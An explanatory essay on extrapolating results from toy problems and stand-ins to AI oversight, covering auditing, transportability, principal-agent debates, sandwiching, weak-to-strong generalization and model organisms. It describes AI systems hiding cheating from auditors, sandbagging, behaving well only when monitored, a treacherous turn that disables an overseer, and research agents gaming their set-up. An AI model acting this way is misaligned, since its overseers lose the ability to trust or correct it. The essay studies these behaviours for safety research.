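| Neutral | People often cannot find the flaw in a very large argument, and AI debaters may or may not have this problem |

Hesse then asked whether the known similarities are causally related to the predicted one. The human debaters got stuck because the arguments were too large for them to search. An AI debater with the same limitation will probably get stuck too, even if it has little else in common with a person. Their shared desire to win is almost no evidence of whether the AI will get stuck. One causal difference can also outweigh many similarities, as unlimited computing power did in the original theory of debate.

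Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its ability to melt metals. He predicted that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal rods, although he knew of no causal connection between this property and the other twelve. He recommended doing the experiment, and his prediction was right.

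A causal connection doesn't guarantee that an analogy will hold either. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, but whales don't have them. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton uses cases like this to argue that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. Each analogy has to be justified by some fact about the two systems, which scientists have to discover by investigating them. A toy problem can therefore suggest which facts to look for in the target, but researchers have to study the target itself to establish them.

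### Comparing the stages most likely to differ

Toxicologists had to compare causes in animals and people to decide whether aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, cause cancer in people. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. Giving people the poison to settle the question would have been unethical. General resemblance couldn't show which animal was the better guide to people, because rats and mice are far more like each other than either is like us.

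The philosopher Daniel Steel used this case in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) to explain comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal step by step, then compare it with the mechanism in people only at the stages where a significant difference is likely. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reports that the first phase of metabolism is similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice are extremely good at making the poison harmless, whereas rats and humans are not. In rats, the poison then binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model.

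Steel wanted to answer a worry he called the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for people, we seem to need to know already how aflatoxins affect people, which would make the rats unnecessary. Steel answers that partial knowledge can be enough. A late stage that every effect has to pass through is especially informative. If exposure to aflatoxins changes that stage in people as it does in rats, the earlier stages must have passed the effect along, even if nobody has observed them (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*).

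We can try this on the random audits of Christiano's score-maximising humans. The audits are supposed to work like this:

audit → auditor finds cheating → score falls → cheating stops paying → honest work.

For a trained AI system, the step from finding cheating to lowering the score probably works much as it does in the toy problem, since developers can set the reward. But auditors might not recognise cheating in work they don't understand. Researchers can study recognition separately by giving auditors real AI work with known faults.

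The last stage is harder to compare. Penalties might make the AI honest, or they might make it better at hiding its cheating, and an auditor who finds nothing wrong couldn't tell which had happened. In the aflatoxin case, the late stages left detectable marks in DNA. A deceptive AI would disguise the most informative stage, so Steel's answer to the circle is weaker for AI than for aflatoxin.

Even a successful comparison supports only a modest conclusion. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) describes Steel's central theorem, which states that a cause has a positive effect in the target if the mechanism is undisrupted in at least some of the target population. For the audits, this might mean that they will prevent some cheating, but we still wouldn't know how much they prevent or what they cost. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so finding the same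 effect in the target doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work.

Khosrowi points out another limitation, which is that policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the target yet. In the aflatoxin case, both the poison and the cancer were already present among people, and researchers only had to connect them. But suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. They will help in another only if people hang them over their beds, and some people have used such nets for fishing. Until someone hands out nets in the second region, there are no data on how people there will use them.

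Khosrowi suggests asking people how they would behave, but warns that they may be overconfident about their own behaviour or have reasons to misreport it. Developers could similarly ask an AI system how it would respond to audits. Its answer would be least reliable if the system were deceiving them, which is the case they worry about most.

Extrapolation sometimes works without such a detailed comparison, as Francesco Guala suggests in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*. Russo describes how the US Federal Communications Commission prepared to auction broadcasting licences in 1994. Economists tested several types of auction in the laboratory, and the one they selected met expectations when the government used it. Unlike the toxicologists, the government could write the rules of the real auction to match those in the laboratory. AI developers can also do this to some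 extent, for example by restricting an AI to short tasks if an oversight method has worked only on short tasks.

### Correcting for a different mix of cases

Someone who needs a number for the target can sometimes calculate it from results in the toy. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial that measures the effect of a treatment on each age group in Los Angeles. New York has an older population, so the average effect there will be different. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the effects for each age, weighted by New York's mix of ages:

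P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z.

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that an experimenter imposes the treatment x. The star marks New York, the target. The formula combines experimental results from Los Angeles with a count of people in New York, so nobody has to run the experiment there.

Now suppose that an oversight method catches 90% of the errors in short tasks and 40% of those in long tasks. Assume for simplicity that each task contains one error. If 80% of the tasks in a toy problem are short, the method catches

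0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

of all errors. In the target only 30% of tasks are short, so the formula predicts

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

A developer who expected 80% would get far less, even though the method works just as well on each kind of task as it did in the toy.

Pearl and Bareinboim show the assumptions behind such a calculation in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary diagram of causes with an S added wherever the two settings might differ. For the oversight method it looks like this:

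S → task length → error caught ← oversight method.

The S points to task length because the mix of tasks is different in the target. The missing arrow from S to "error caught" represents the assumption that errors in tasks of the same length are equally easy to catch in both settings. If S pointed to every variable, we could learn nothing about the target from the toy. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", but drawing a selection diagram requires them to state their assumptions.

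It also matters what researchers measure. Suppose they record the length of the AI's report because they have no record of the length of the task. In the toy, short tasks always produce short reports and long tasks produce long ones, so the two measures agree. In the target, the AI writes more concisely, and 60% of its reports are short although only 30% of its tasks are. Reweighting by report length would predict

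0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%,

when the correct figure is still 55%. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which language skill stands in for age. They show that the data alone cannot always reveal whether reweighting is appropriate, because two diagrams that call for different formulas can fit the same observations.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a complete procedure for deciding from a selection diagram whether an effect can be carried over and, if it can, for finding the correct formula. But the procedure takes the diagram as given. Someone still needs evidence that the arrows are right, so the extrapolator's circle remains.

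Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: their mix of cases, how strongly each factor acts, and which causes are connected at all. Reweighting corrects only for the mix. For example, extra lessons might help pupils in one school system but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra lessons. Counting the pupils who take the lessons would not reveal this reversal.

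### When the overseen system adapts

An AI system that learns while someone oversees it can change both the mix of errors and the chance of catching them. Suppose that training penalises the AI for every error the overseer catches. The AI might learn to avoid errors in short tasks but continue to make them in long ones. If only 10% of the remaining errors are in short tasks, the overseer catches

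0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

of them. The formula still works here, provided that the developer uses the mix that exists once oversight has begun. A count from before that would give the wrong answer.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe a medical version of this problem. If researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies will start selling products that lower cholesterol, and the levels doctors see will change. Pearl and Bareinboim can still derive a correct formula, but only by making assumptions about which causal link has changed.

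The AI might also learn to make its errors harder to spot. Say the overseer now catches 50% of errors in short tasks and 10% in long ones. With the target's original mix, the overall rate is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%,

whereas reweighting the toy's results still gives 55%. No choice of weights can correct this. Any weighted average of 90% and 40% lies between those two numbers, and the true rate is below both. In the selection diagram, there is now an arrow from S to "error caught". The developer needs the new rates, and if the only way to get them is to measure them in the target, the toy's rates have become useless.

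Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. A model that forecasts the economy well may fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because people respond to the policy by changing how they make decisions. Steel calls such policies structure-altering interventions. Trott retells one of his examples, an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they began renting machines rather than hiring labourers. Poorer villagers lost wages, and the landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured them a supply of workers.

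The toy's results may still set an upper limit. If adaptation can only make errors harder to catch, the overseer will catch at most 55% of them with this mix of tasks. To get a more useful estimate, researchers have to add adaptation to the toy by training a system against the oversight method until the catch rate stops falling. Even then, the estimate will be too high if the real AI is better than the trained system at getting around the method.

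### Proxies for an experiment nobody can afford

Researchers who study large AI models often cannot run the experiment they would like to, because training one model costs so much. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, examine the cheaper experiments that researchers run instead. They borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences, which apply equally well to the oversight example:

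| Validity | What it asks | How a 90% catch rate could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the amount of data? | The overseer caught 9 errors out of 10, and the true rate could easily be 60% |
| Internal | Did the treatment cause the result? | The overseer would have caught the same errors without the method |
| External | Does the effect also hold in the target? | The real AI's tasks are longer |
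| Construct | Do the treatment and the measurement match the question? | The errors were typing mistakes, but the developer is worried about sabotage |

A proxy experiment replaces part of the ideal experiment with something that takes fewer resources. A proxy model is usually a smaller version of the model of interest, and the main doubt is whether results from the proxy also hold for that model (external validity). König and colleagues report some impressive successes. For example, the developers of a model with 67 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions are most reliable for validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

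Predictions from small models can fail when something besides size changes. Several groups found that their formulas held only while the training data mix stayed the same. Small models also cannot show a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. This is a serious limitation for AI control, because a model might need considerable ability before it could deceive an overseer.

With a proxy treatment, researchers keep the model but replace the treatment they want to study with a cheaper one. For example, they may want to know how much private information a model reveals if its original training data included private documents. Retraining the model from scratch is too expensive, so they give the finished model extra training on the documents, often going through them several times. This overstates the leak, because models remember repeated documents better and tend to forget those they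 saw once, early in training. The experiment lacks construct validity because it measures the effect of the extra training instead of the effect of including the documents in the original data.

Some researchers use a proxy for a model's score on a long test, estimating it from a small selection of the questions. König and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates fail for the best models, so a developer who relied on the estimates could overlook the best model.

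A single study can use several proxies at once. Guan and Hou's debate experiment, for example, used small models, AI judges and a substitute reward for Bob. Each substitution is a separate reason the results might not apply to the debates the theory describes.

König and colleagues note that proxy models alone cannot establish that a result holds at a larger scale. Someone has to train a larger model and check. Researchers trust predictions of validation loss partly because they have checked such predictions many times, but they have no comparable record for predictions of how well an oversight method will work on a more capable AI.

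### Questions to ask of any toy

These ideas suggest some questions that anyone can ask before relying on a toy problem:

1. What produces the result in the toy, step by step?
2. At which step is the target most likely to be different?
3. Can anyone observe that step in the target without running the whole scheme?
4. Does the target differ only in its mix of cases, or also in how the causes act?
5. Will the overseen system change its behaviour in response to the method?
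6. Do the treatment and outcome in the toy match the ones we care about?
7. Could the toy have given the opposite answer?

We can easily forget to ask whether the toy could have given the opposite answer. A result may look like a discovery when the model's assumptions made it inevitable. This possibility was central to a dispute about whether economics gives us reason to doubt predictions of an AI catastrophe.

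### Do economic models of delegation rule out catastrophe?

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something for her. The agent may know things the principal doesn't, or do things she can't see. The agent can therefore earn more than she would otherwise have to pay, and economists call the extra amount an agency rent.

Christiano had described a future in which AI systems get better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as raising a company's profits or reducing complaints to the police. These goals gradually diverge from what people want. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit the large literature on principals and agents. He took Christiano to be predicting that more capable AI agents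 would extract rents so large that people would be worse off than without them.

Hanson noted that economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet the rents those agents earn are still modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and thought it far from obvious that the king would be worse off if all the candidates were cleverer. He thought that anyone who claims AI will be radically different from other agents has to argue for it.

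In the comments, Christiano answered that these models also assume that the principal is perfectly rational. A principal who cannot follow her agent's reasoning is much like one who lacks information, and economists agree that lacking information makes delegation work out worse for the principal. He added that the king could be worse off if a neighbouring king acquired much smarter advisers. To keep up, the first king would have to defer to his own advisers more and more on matters he no longer understood.

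Hanson replied that only some kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't obviously have more of this information. He said that some models do include principals who are less than fully rational, and that these models don't show huge extra rents. He asked for a concrete model in which an intelligence gap creates a large problem.

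Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later reviewed the literature to see what it could contribute. They searched extensively and consulted several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also found that the principal knows every action the agent could take in the vast majority of models, so those models cannot represent an AI that does something catastrophic nobody had thought of.

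Some invented numbers show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that an AI's work is worth 10 to its principal, but that there is a 20% chance it will find a harmful action that costs her 100. Using the AI is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

on average. A rational principal who knows this will do the work without the AI, which we can count as 0. A principal who has never thought of the harmful action expects to gain 10, so she uses the AI and loses 12 on average. We could make the harm a thousand times greater and the informed principal would still get 0. In a model where the principal is rational and fully informed, being able to delegate can never make her worse off on average, so the model could not have predicted a catastrophe for her, however likely one was.

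A model with an unaware principal would have the opposite fault. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, told them that it is easy to write down a model in which the principal rewards a result without realising that the agent can achieve it by killing everyone. The disaster follows immediately from the assumptions, and he thought this might be why economists have paid little attention to such models. He did not think the literature shows that such outcomes cannot happen. Neither kind of model can settle the main question, whether people will overlook a catastrophic action, because the answer is assumed in both.

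The models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this was plausible if AI was about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the contracts, but not if AI could overpower human institutions. They argued that people would stop using AI if they couldn't enforce contracts with it, but this is reassuring only if people notice the problem while they can still stop.

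The outcome that economists measure is another source of disagreement. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he was not predicting unusually large rents. He expected people to become richer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict, but he thought AI systems could use ordinary rents to gain influence until they rivalled humanity. Principal-agent models measure how much an agent earns from a job, not what it does with its earnings. The size of the rent is therefore a proxy for the outcome in Christiano's scenario, and a small rent in each transaction would not rule out a large eventual loss of human influence. Carlier and Davidson nevertheless thought Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable.

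Hanson's strongest argument does not require principals to be perfectly rational. People have long relied on doctors, lawyers and ministers who know more than they do, and have usually gained from it. AI systems are also far easier to copy than skilled workers, so principals would have many agents to choose from, and this competition could keep rents low. A critic who says AI is different should be able to identify the cause that differs and model it.

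Christiano can point to some such causes. Human advisers are only somewhat cleverer than the people they advise, and they live under laws they cannot easily overthrow. Carlier and Davidson cite research which found that rents grow as tasks become more complex and opaque, and AI may take on tasks that no person can follow. Copies of one AI might also coordinate easily, which would weaken the competition among them. Hanson himself lists such coordination among the things that make delegation harder. A principal might also recognise the danger and accept it to avoid falling behind her rivals, with other people bearing most of the harm.

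The literature is therefore weak evidence against a catastrophe, since most of its models leave out the causes that could produce one. But it is useful for estimating how much AI systems might earn and what would limit their earnings. Carlier and Davidson suggested that military security might offer a closer comparison for many AI risks, because guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were protecting. A guard needs weapons and access to the ruler to do his job, and both also let him betray her. Researchers could study how rulers have protected themselves from betrayal, although few rulers had guards much cleverer than they were.

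## Testing with stand-ins for the systems that matter

Researchers can test an oversight method before anyone has to depend on it by using stand-ins, which are people or existing models that take the place of the AI or overseer they ultimately care about. These experiments are more realistic than pure toy problems because nobody decides in advance how a trained model will behave. But what they can show depends on who or what the researchers replace.

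### Overseers who know less than the model

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed working on tasks where existing AI knows more than some people. Her example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose training text included a great deal about medicine. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to work out how people without medical knowledge could get the best advice the model could give.

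Cotra called one version of this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training would try to get reliable advice from the model, and doctors would grade the result. Cotra agreed with a commenter that neither the experts nor their data should be used in training. Otherwise the method might work only because of expert help, which will not be available once AI surpasses every expert. She also preferred "fuzzy" tasks like health advice to games like Go, where the rules already provide a perfect training signal.

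One commenter expected sandwiching to be very hard, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract because she doesn't know the law, but the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. She would usually end up with a much better contract if she were also a legal expert.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the proposal into an experiment at the AI company Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may outperform their overseers at most of the skills a task requires. A full sandwiching study has an inner loop, in which the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, and an outer loop, in which experts grade the outcome and the researchers revise the technique. The aim is a technique that works in the inner loop on the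 first attempt, without expert grading.

In their own, simpler experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used for debates. Participants had only five minutes for each of these questions, too little to read the story, so even capable readers were weak overseers.

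| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, the average participant closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and about 63% on the reading questions. Participants learned to rely on the model for facts but not for arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer separately and reset the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies. Others asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

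However, the participants were often too confident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some accepted plausible but false claims because they had no good way to check them. An overseer who is confidently wrong will approve flawed work instead of asking for more evidence or rejecting it, as an unsure overseer could. This model had been trained to be helpful, so one trying to mislead the participants might have done much more damage.

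Bowman and colleagues had also made the problem easier. They used answer keys in place of the experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question. Participants could therefore learn which of their strategies worked, whereas the overseer of a superhuman AI would have to decide without an answer key whether a method was good enough to use. The researchers also left out the best participant in each of the two groups of five. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help and knew too much to represent a weak overseer, but leaving them out made it harder to notice when the model's help was useless.

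Later experiments include some of the difficulty that earlier ones left out. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without the relevant expertise direct a model that is writing software requirements, and experts evaluate only the finished document. There is no answer key for such a document, and the users cannot fully say what they want at the start.

The gap in skill between the overseer and the model also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that measured oversight in four games involving debate, social deduction, hidden flaws in code and simulated conflict. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the benefits of teaming people with AI depend heavily on the task.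 A good result from one sandwiching experiment is therefore weak evidence about a larger gap or a different kind of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### A weak model as the teacher

Experiments with people are slow, and the model has to be worse than some available expert. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided both problems by using a small model in place of the human overseer. The experiment, run at OpenAI, had three steps, which later researchers have often copied:

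1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

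PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct answers 90%, and the large model trained by the small one 75%. Then the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the large model copied the small one perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct answers.

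The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in its earlier training. The teacher only has to give enough good examples for the student to recognise the task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The danger is that the student instead learns to predict the teacher's answers.

Burns and colleagues tried this with models related to GPT-4 that differed enormously in the computing power used to train them. The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better varied with the task:

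| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | About 0.25 with the weakest teacher and strongest student | Rewarding the student for trusting its own judgement raised this to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1 | Extra training on the text of the conversations added 0.1 to 0.2 |

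The worst result was on predicting people's preferences, the task most relevant to AI control. Developers train reward models to make these predictions and then use the models to train chatbots, so a reward model that learns its overseers' mistakes passes them on to the chatbot. None of the improvements worked on every task. The chain of models helped with chess but made little difference on the language tests and none on the preference task.

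A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In the example above, a PGR of 0.8 would mean an accuracy of 84%, so the student would be wrong 16% of the time instead of 10%. The measure doesn't distinguish harmless slips from mistakes a hostile system would choose to make. It also requires correct answers for the third step, so nobody could calculate it for a task that people can't grade.

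Burns and colleagues listed two differences between their experiments and the real case that could make their results too optimistic. The first is that copying the teacher may be much easier in the real case. In their experiments, larger students were less likely than smaller ones to repeat the teacher's mistakes, perhaps because a large model has trouble fitting the errors of a small one. But models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting human errors, and a student overseen by people could then get a perfect score by saying whatever a person would say.

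The other disanalogy, leakage, is that the students had probably seen people answer similar questions in their original training text, which made their knowledge easy to bring out. A superhuman system's most important knowledge would not appear in anything people had written. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier, to teach image models that had learned without any labels, and these models still did much better than AlexNet. The researchers also suggested having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models, to see whether human mistakes have the same effect as a small model's mistakes.

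Theorists have since tried to explain when the student outperforms its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and finds that they come mainly from the teacher's quality and what the training rewards. For one class of problems, under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns against training the student for too long. This fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose students often improved at first when the gap between teacher and student was large, then got worse as they began to learn the teacher's mistakes.

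### A near-perfect score that didn't transfer

In 2026 AI agents scored far higher than people on this problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

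In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers tried the agents' methods on new tasks without redesigning them. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code. The code result was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a publicly released model, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up, it had scored 0.78 on the small models. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested on Claude Sonnet 4.

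How the method works suggests why it failed. It first asks the strong model, in several different ways, which of two answers is better. It uses the strength of these preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, corrects them, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. On the company's data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they caused this by only asking the model to choose between the letters A and B, without letting it reason first. Either way, they could have measured the strength of the preferences on Sonnet 4 before running the rest of the method, which is the kind of check that comparing causes step by step is meant to suggest.

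The high score on the small models also depended on feedback that would be unavailable in the target setting, where people cannot grade the task. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and learn the PGR of each one. Some agents also exploited the set-up. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries. The remaining results show that a weak teacher's labels can be enough to bring out nearly all of the small student's ability at a task, but not that anyone could find the right method without an answer key.

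### Models trained to misbehave

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments use a substitute for the overseer. Researchers can also use a substitute for the dangerous AI. A model organism is a model that they deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. *Three types of model organism* separates them by purpose:

| Type | Example | What researchers hope to conclude |
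|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password | A safeguard that works here will also work on real models |
| Natural | A model that becomes broadly malicious after ordinary training on a narrow task | Realistic training could cause this failure |
| Constructed | A model trained on a specification that tells it to scheme | Real models with this property would behave similarly |

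These conclusions need different evidence. A natural organism has to come from a training process that a developer might use, but it doesn't have to be hard to catch. A constructed organism can come from a process that no developer would use, as long as the resulting model behaves like the real thing. The post suggests building constructed organisms in several independent ways and trusting only the behaviour they share. Some commenters complained that the categories overlap, since a researcher might use the same scheming model to test a safeguard and to learn how schemers behave.

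The inference from a worst-case organism is the most ambitious, because it is supposed to justify relying on a safeguard. Like Christiano's worst-case reasoning on paper, it requires the organism to be at least as hard to handle as the real AI. One commenter thought "hope" was the right word for this assumption, and that relying on it showed a bad approach to security. The reply was that researchers should have good reasons to think the organism is harder to handle, not just hope that it is. Another view in the discussion was that model organisms can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't.

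Such reasons are hard to find. Suppose researchers train a model to hide its skill at writing malicious code, and a little further training brings the skill back. The skill may have been easy to recover because the researchers trained the model to hide it only briefly, at the end of training. If a real model had learned to hide its skill over months, the same further training might not recover it, even if the model's tendency to hide the skill were weaker.

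### The same quirk, made in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter. They trained 61 models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They then tested how easily interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, could reveal each quirk.

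Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six add the quirk to a finished model by training it on sample conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each used alone or mixed with unrelated text. The seventh is more realistic because it works the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training. They made another 96 models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the outputs of a model that has the quirk.

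A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the realistic version. The researchers also left out a group of submarine models because an investigator could guess the quirk from the models' ordinary answers, without examining their internals.

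One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It had to reveal the quirk while the model was responding to prompts that had nothing to do with it. Its success varied widely:

| How the model got its quirk | How often the oracle revealed it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, realistic method only | 10.8% |
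| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a finished model later trained on pairs of answers | 6.0% |

The realistic method usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret, with exceptions for some of the other tools. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual organisms are easy to read partly because their training text is stylistically odd and leaves a trace. A distilled model learns the quirk from another model's normal-sounding answers, so it doesn't pick up this trace.

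More realistic training did not always make detection harder. Mixing in unrelated text makes training more realistic, because real training data is varied. In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four, whereas earlier researchers had found that it reliably hides a quirk. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes with the base model. A tool's score on one kind of organism is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on another, let alone on a model that nobody had deliberately altered.

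The models had only about a billion parameters, which is probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a taste for Italian food is very different from a plan to sabotage research. The study cannot determine whether real deception might be easier to find, because it would need more elaborate reasoning, or harder, because it would develop over a much longer period of training. Distillation is an easy way to make models that are hard to interpret, but that difficulty does not make them realistic, and there is no particular reason to think that a deceptive AI would resemble them. The researchers recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, and always reporting how often each model shows its quirk.

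One team built a collection of deceptive models by training or prompting them to behave well when told they were being monitored and badly otherwise. It then tried to detect the deception from the models' internals. The team's leader similarly concluded that the models were "too toy" for the results to transfer, even to the best models of the day. Most were versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that reasoned poorly about its situation. The cue to behave well was usually an explicit statement that they were being monitored, and models that faked good behaviour in one setting often failed to do so in another.

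He still favoured the approach but wanted hundreds or even thousands of varied organisms. He argued that someone deciding whether to take a vaccine would rather see a trial on thousands of different people than on one person who closely resembled them. This is a good argument for variety, but the people in a vaccine trial are the same species as the patient. A thousand organisms built from today's models could all lack the same ability, such as noticing a subtle test, and a detector that works only on models without that ability would pass every time. The collection should therefore vary the features most likely to defeat the detector, not just the topics the models lie about.

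### Whether weak systems can stand in for much stronger ones

These stand-ins are all less capable than the AI that worries researchers most. Some researchers think this makes results from them nearly worthless for the decisive case, which they expect to happen only once. An AI that cannot overpower its overseers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they would correct it if it didn't. That reason disappears if it later becomes able to overpower them. All the earlier tests will have taken place while good behaviour was its best strategy, and failing the first test afterwards could be catastrophic.

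The stronger system might also be a different kind of system. A tool that reads a model's internal activity works only if the relevant reasoning happens inside the model. An agent with internet access might store notes and plans elsewhere, or divide its reasoning among several systems, none of which contains the whole plan. Some tests also work only because current models don't recognise them. For example, researchers can write the first few words of a model's answer and let it continue, which sometimes gets it to reveal something it would otherwise hide, but a more capable model might recognise this technique.

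Other researchers reply that many safety methods depend on properties that can be tested in weaker models. If a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand those of current models. If it requires that a model cannot tell a test from real use, they can measure how often current models can tell the difference. Developers could then choose methods that have no special reason to fail when failure becomes catastrophic. Several such methods might still fail, but probably not all at the same moment and without warning.

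Cotra discusses the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well during training and betrays people later, as an objection to her own proposal. She admits sandwiching isn't designed to uncover it. But she thinks it quite likely that "mini-treachery" would come before the full-blown kind, and that researchers who had worked with large models would know where to look for it. They might even produce it on purpose by giving a model a simulated overseer that it could disable with enough skill, then training more and more capable versions. If the model behaved perfectly until it was able to win, then disabled the overseer on its first attempt, this would confirm the pessimists' fear about sudden change, but researchers could also check whether any of their detectors had given a warning.

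A more gradual strategy is to have each generation of AI oversee a slightly stronger one, so that no overseer is much weaker than the model it oversees. Burns and colleagues tried a simple version of this with chains of models, and it helped only with chess. Small errors can also build up. If each step preserves good behaviour with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent, ten steps preserve it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The 0.95 is invented, but anyone who relies on a chain of overseers needs an estimate of the real probability and a way to notice when a step has failed.

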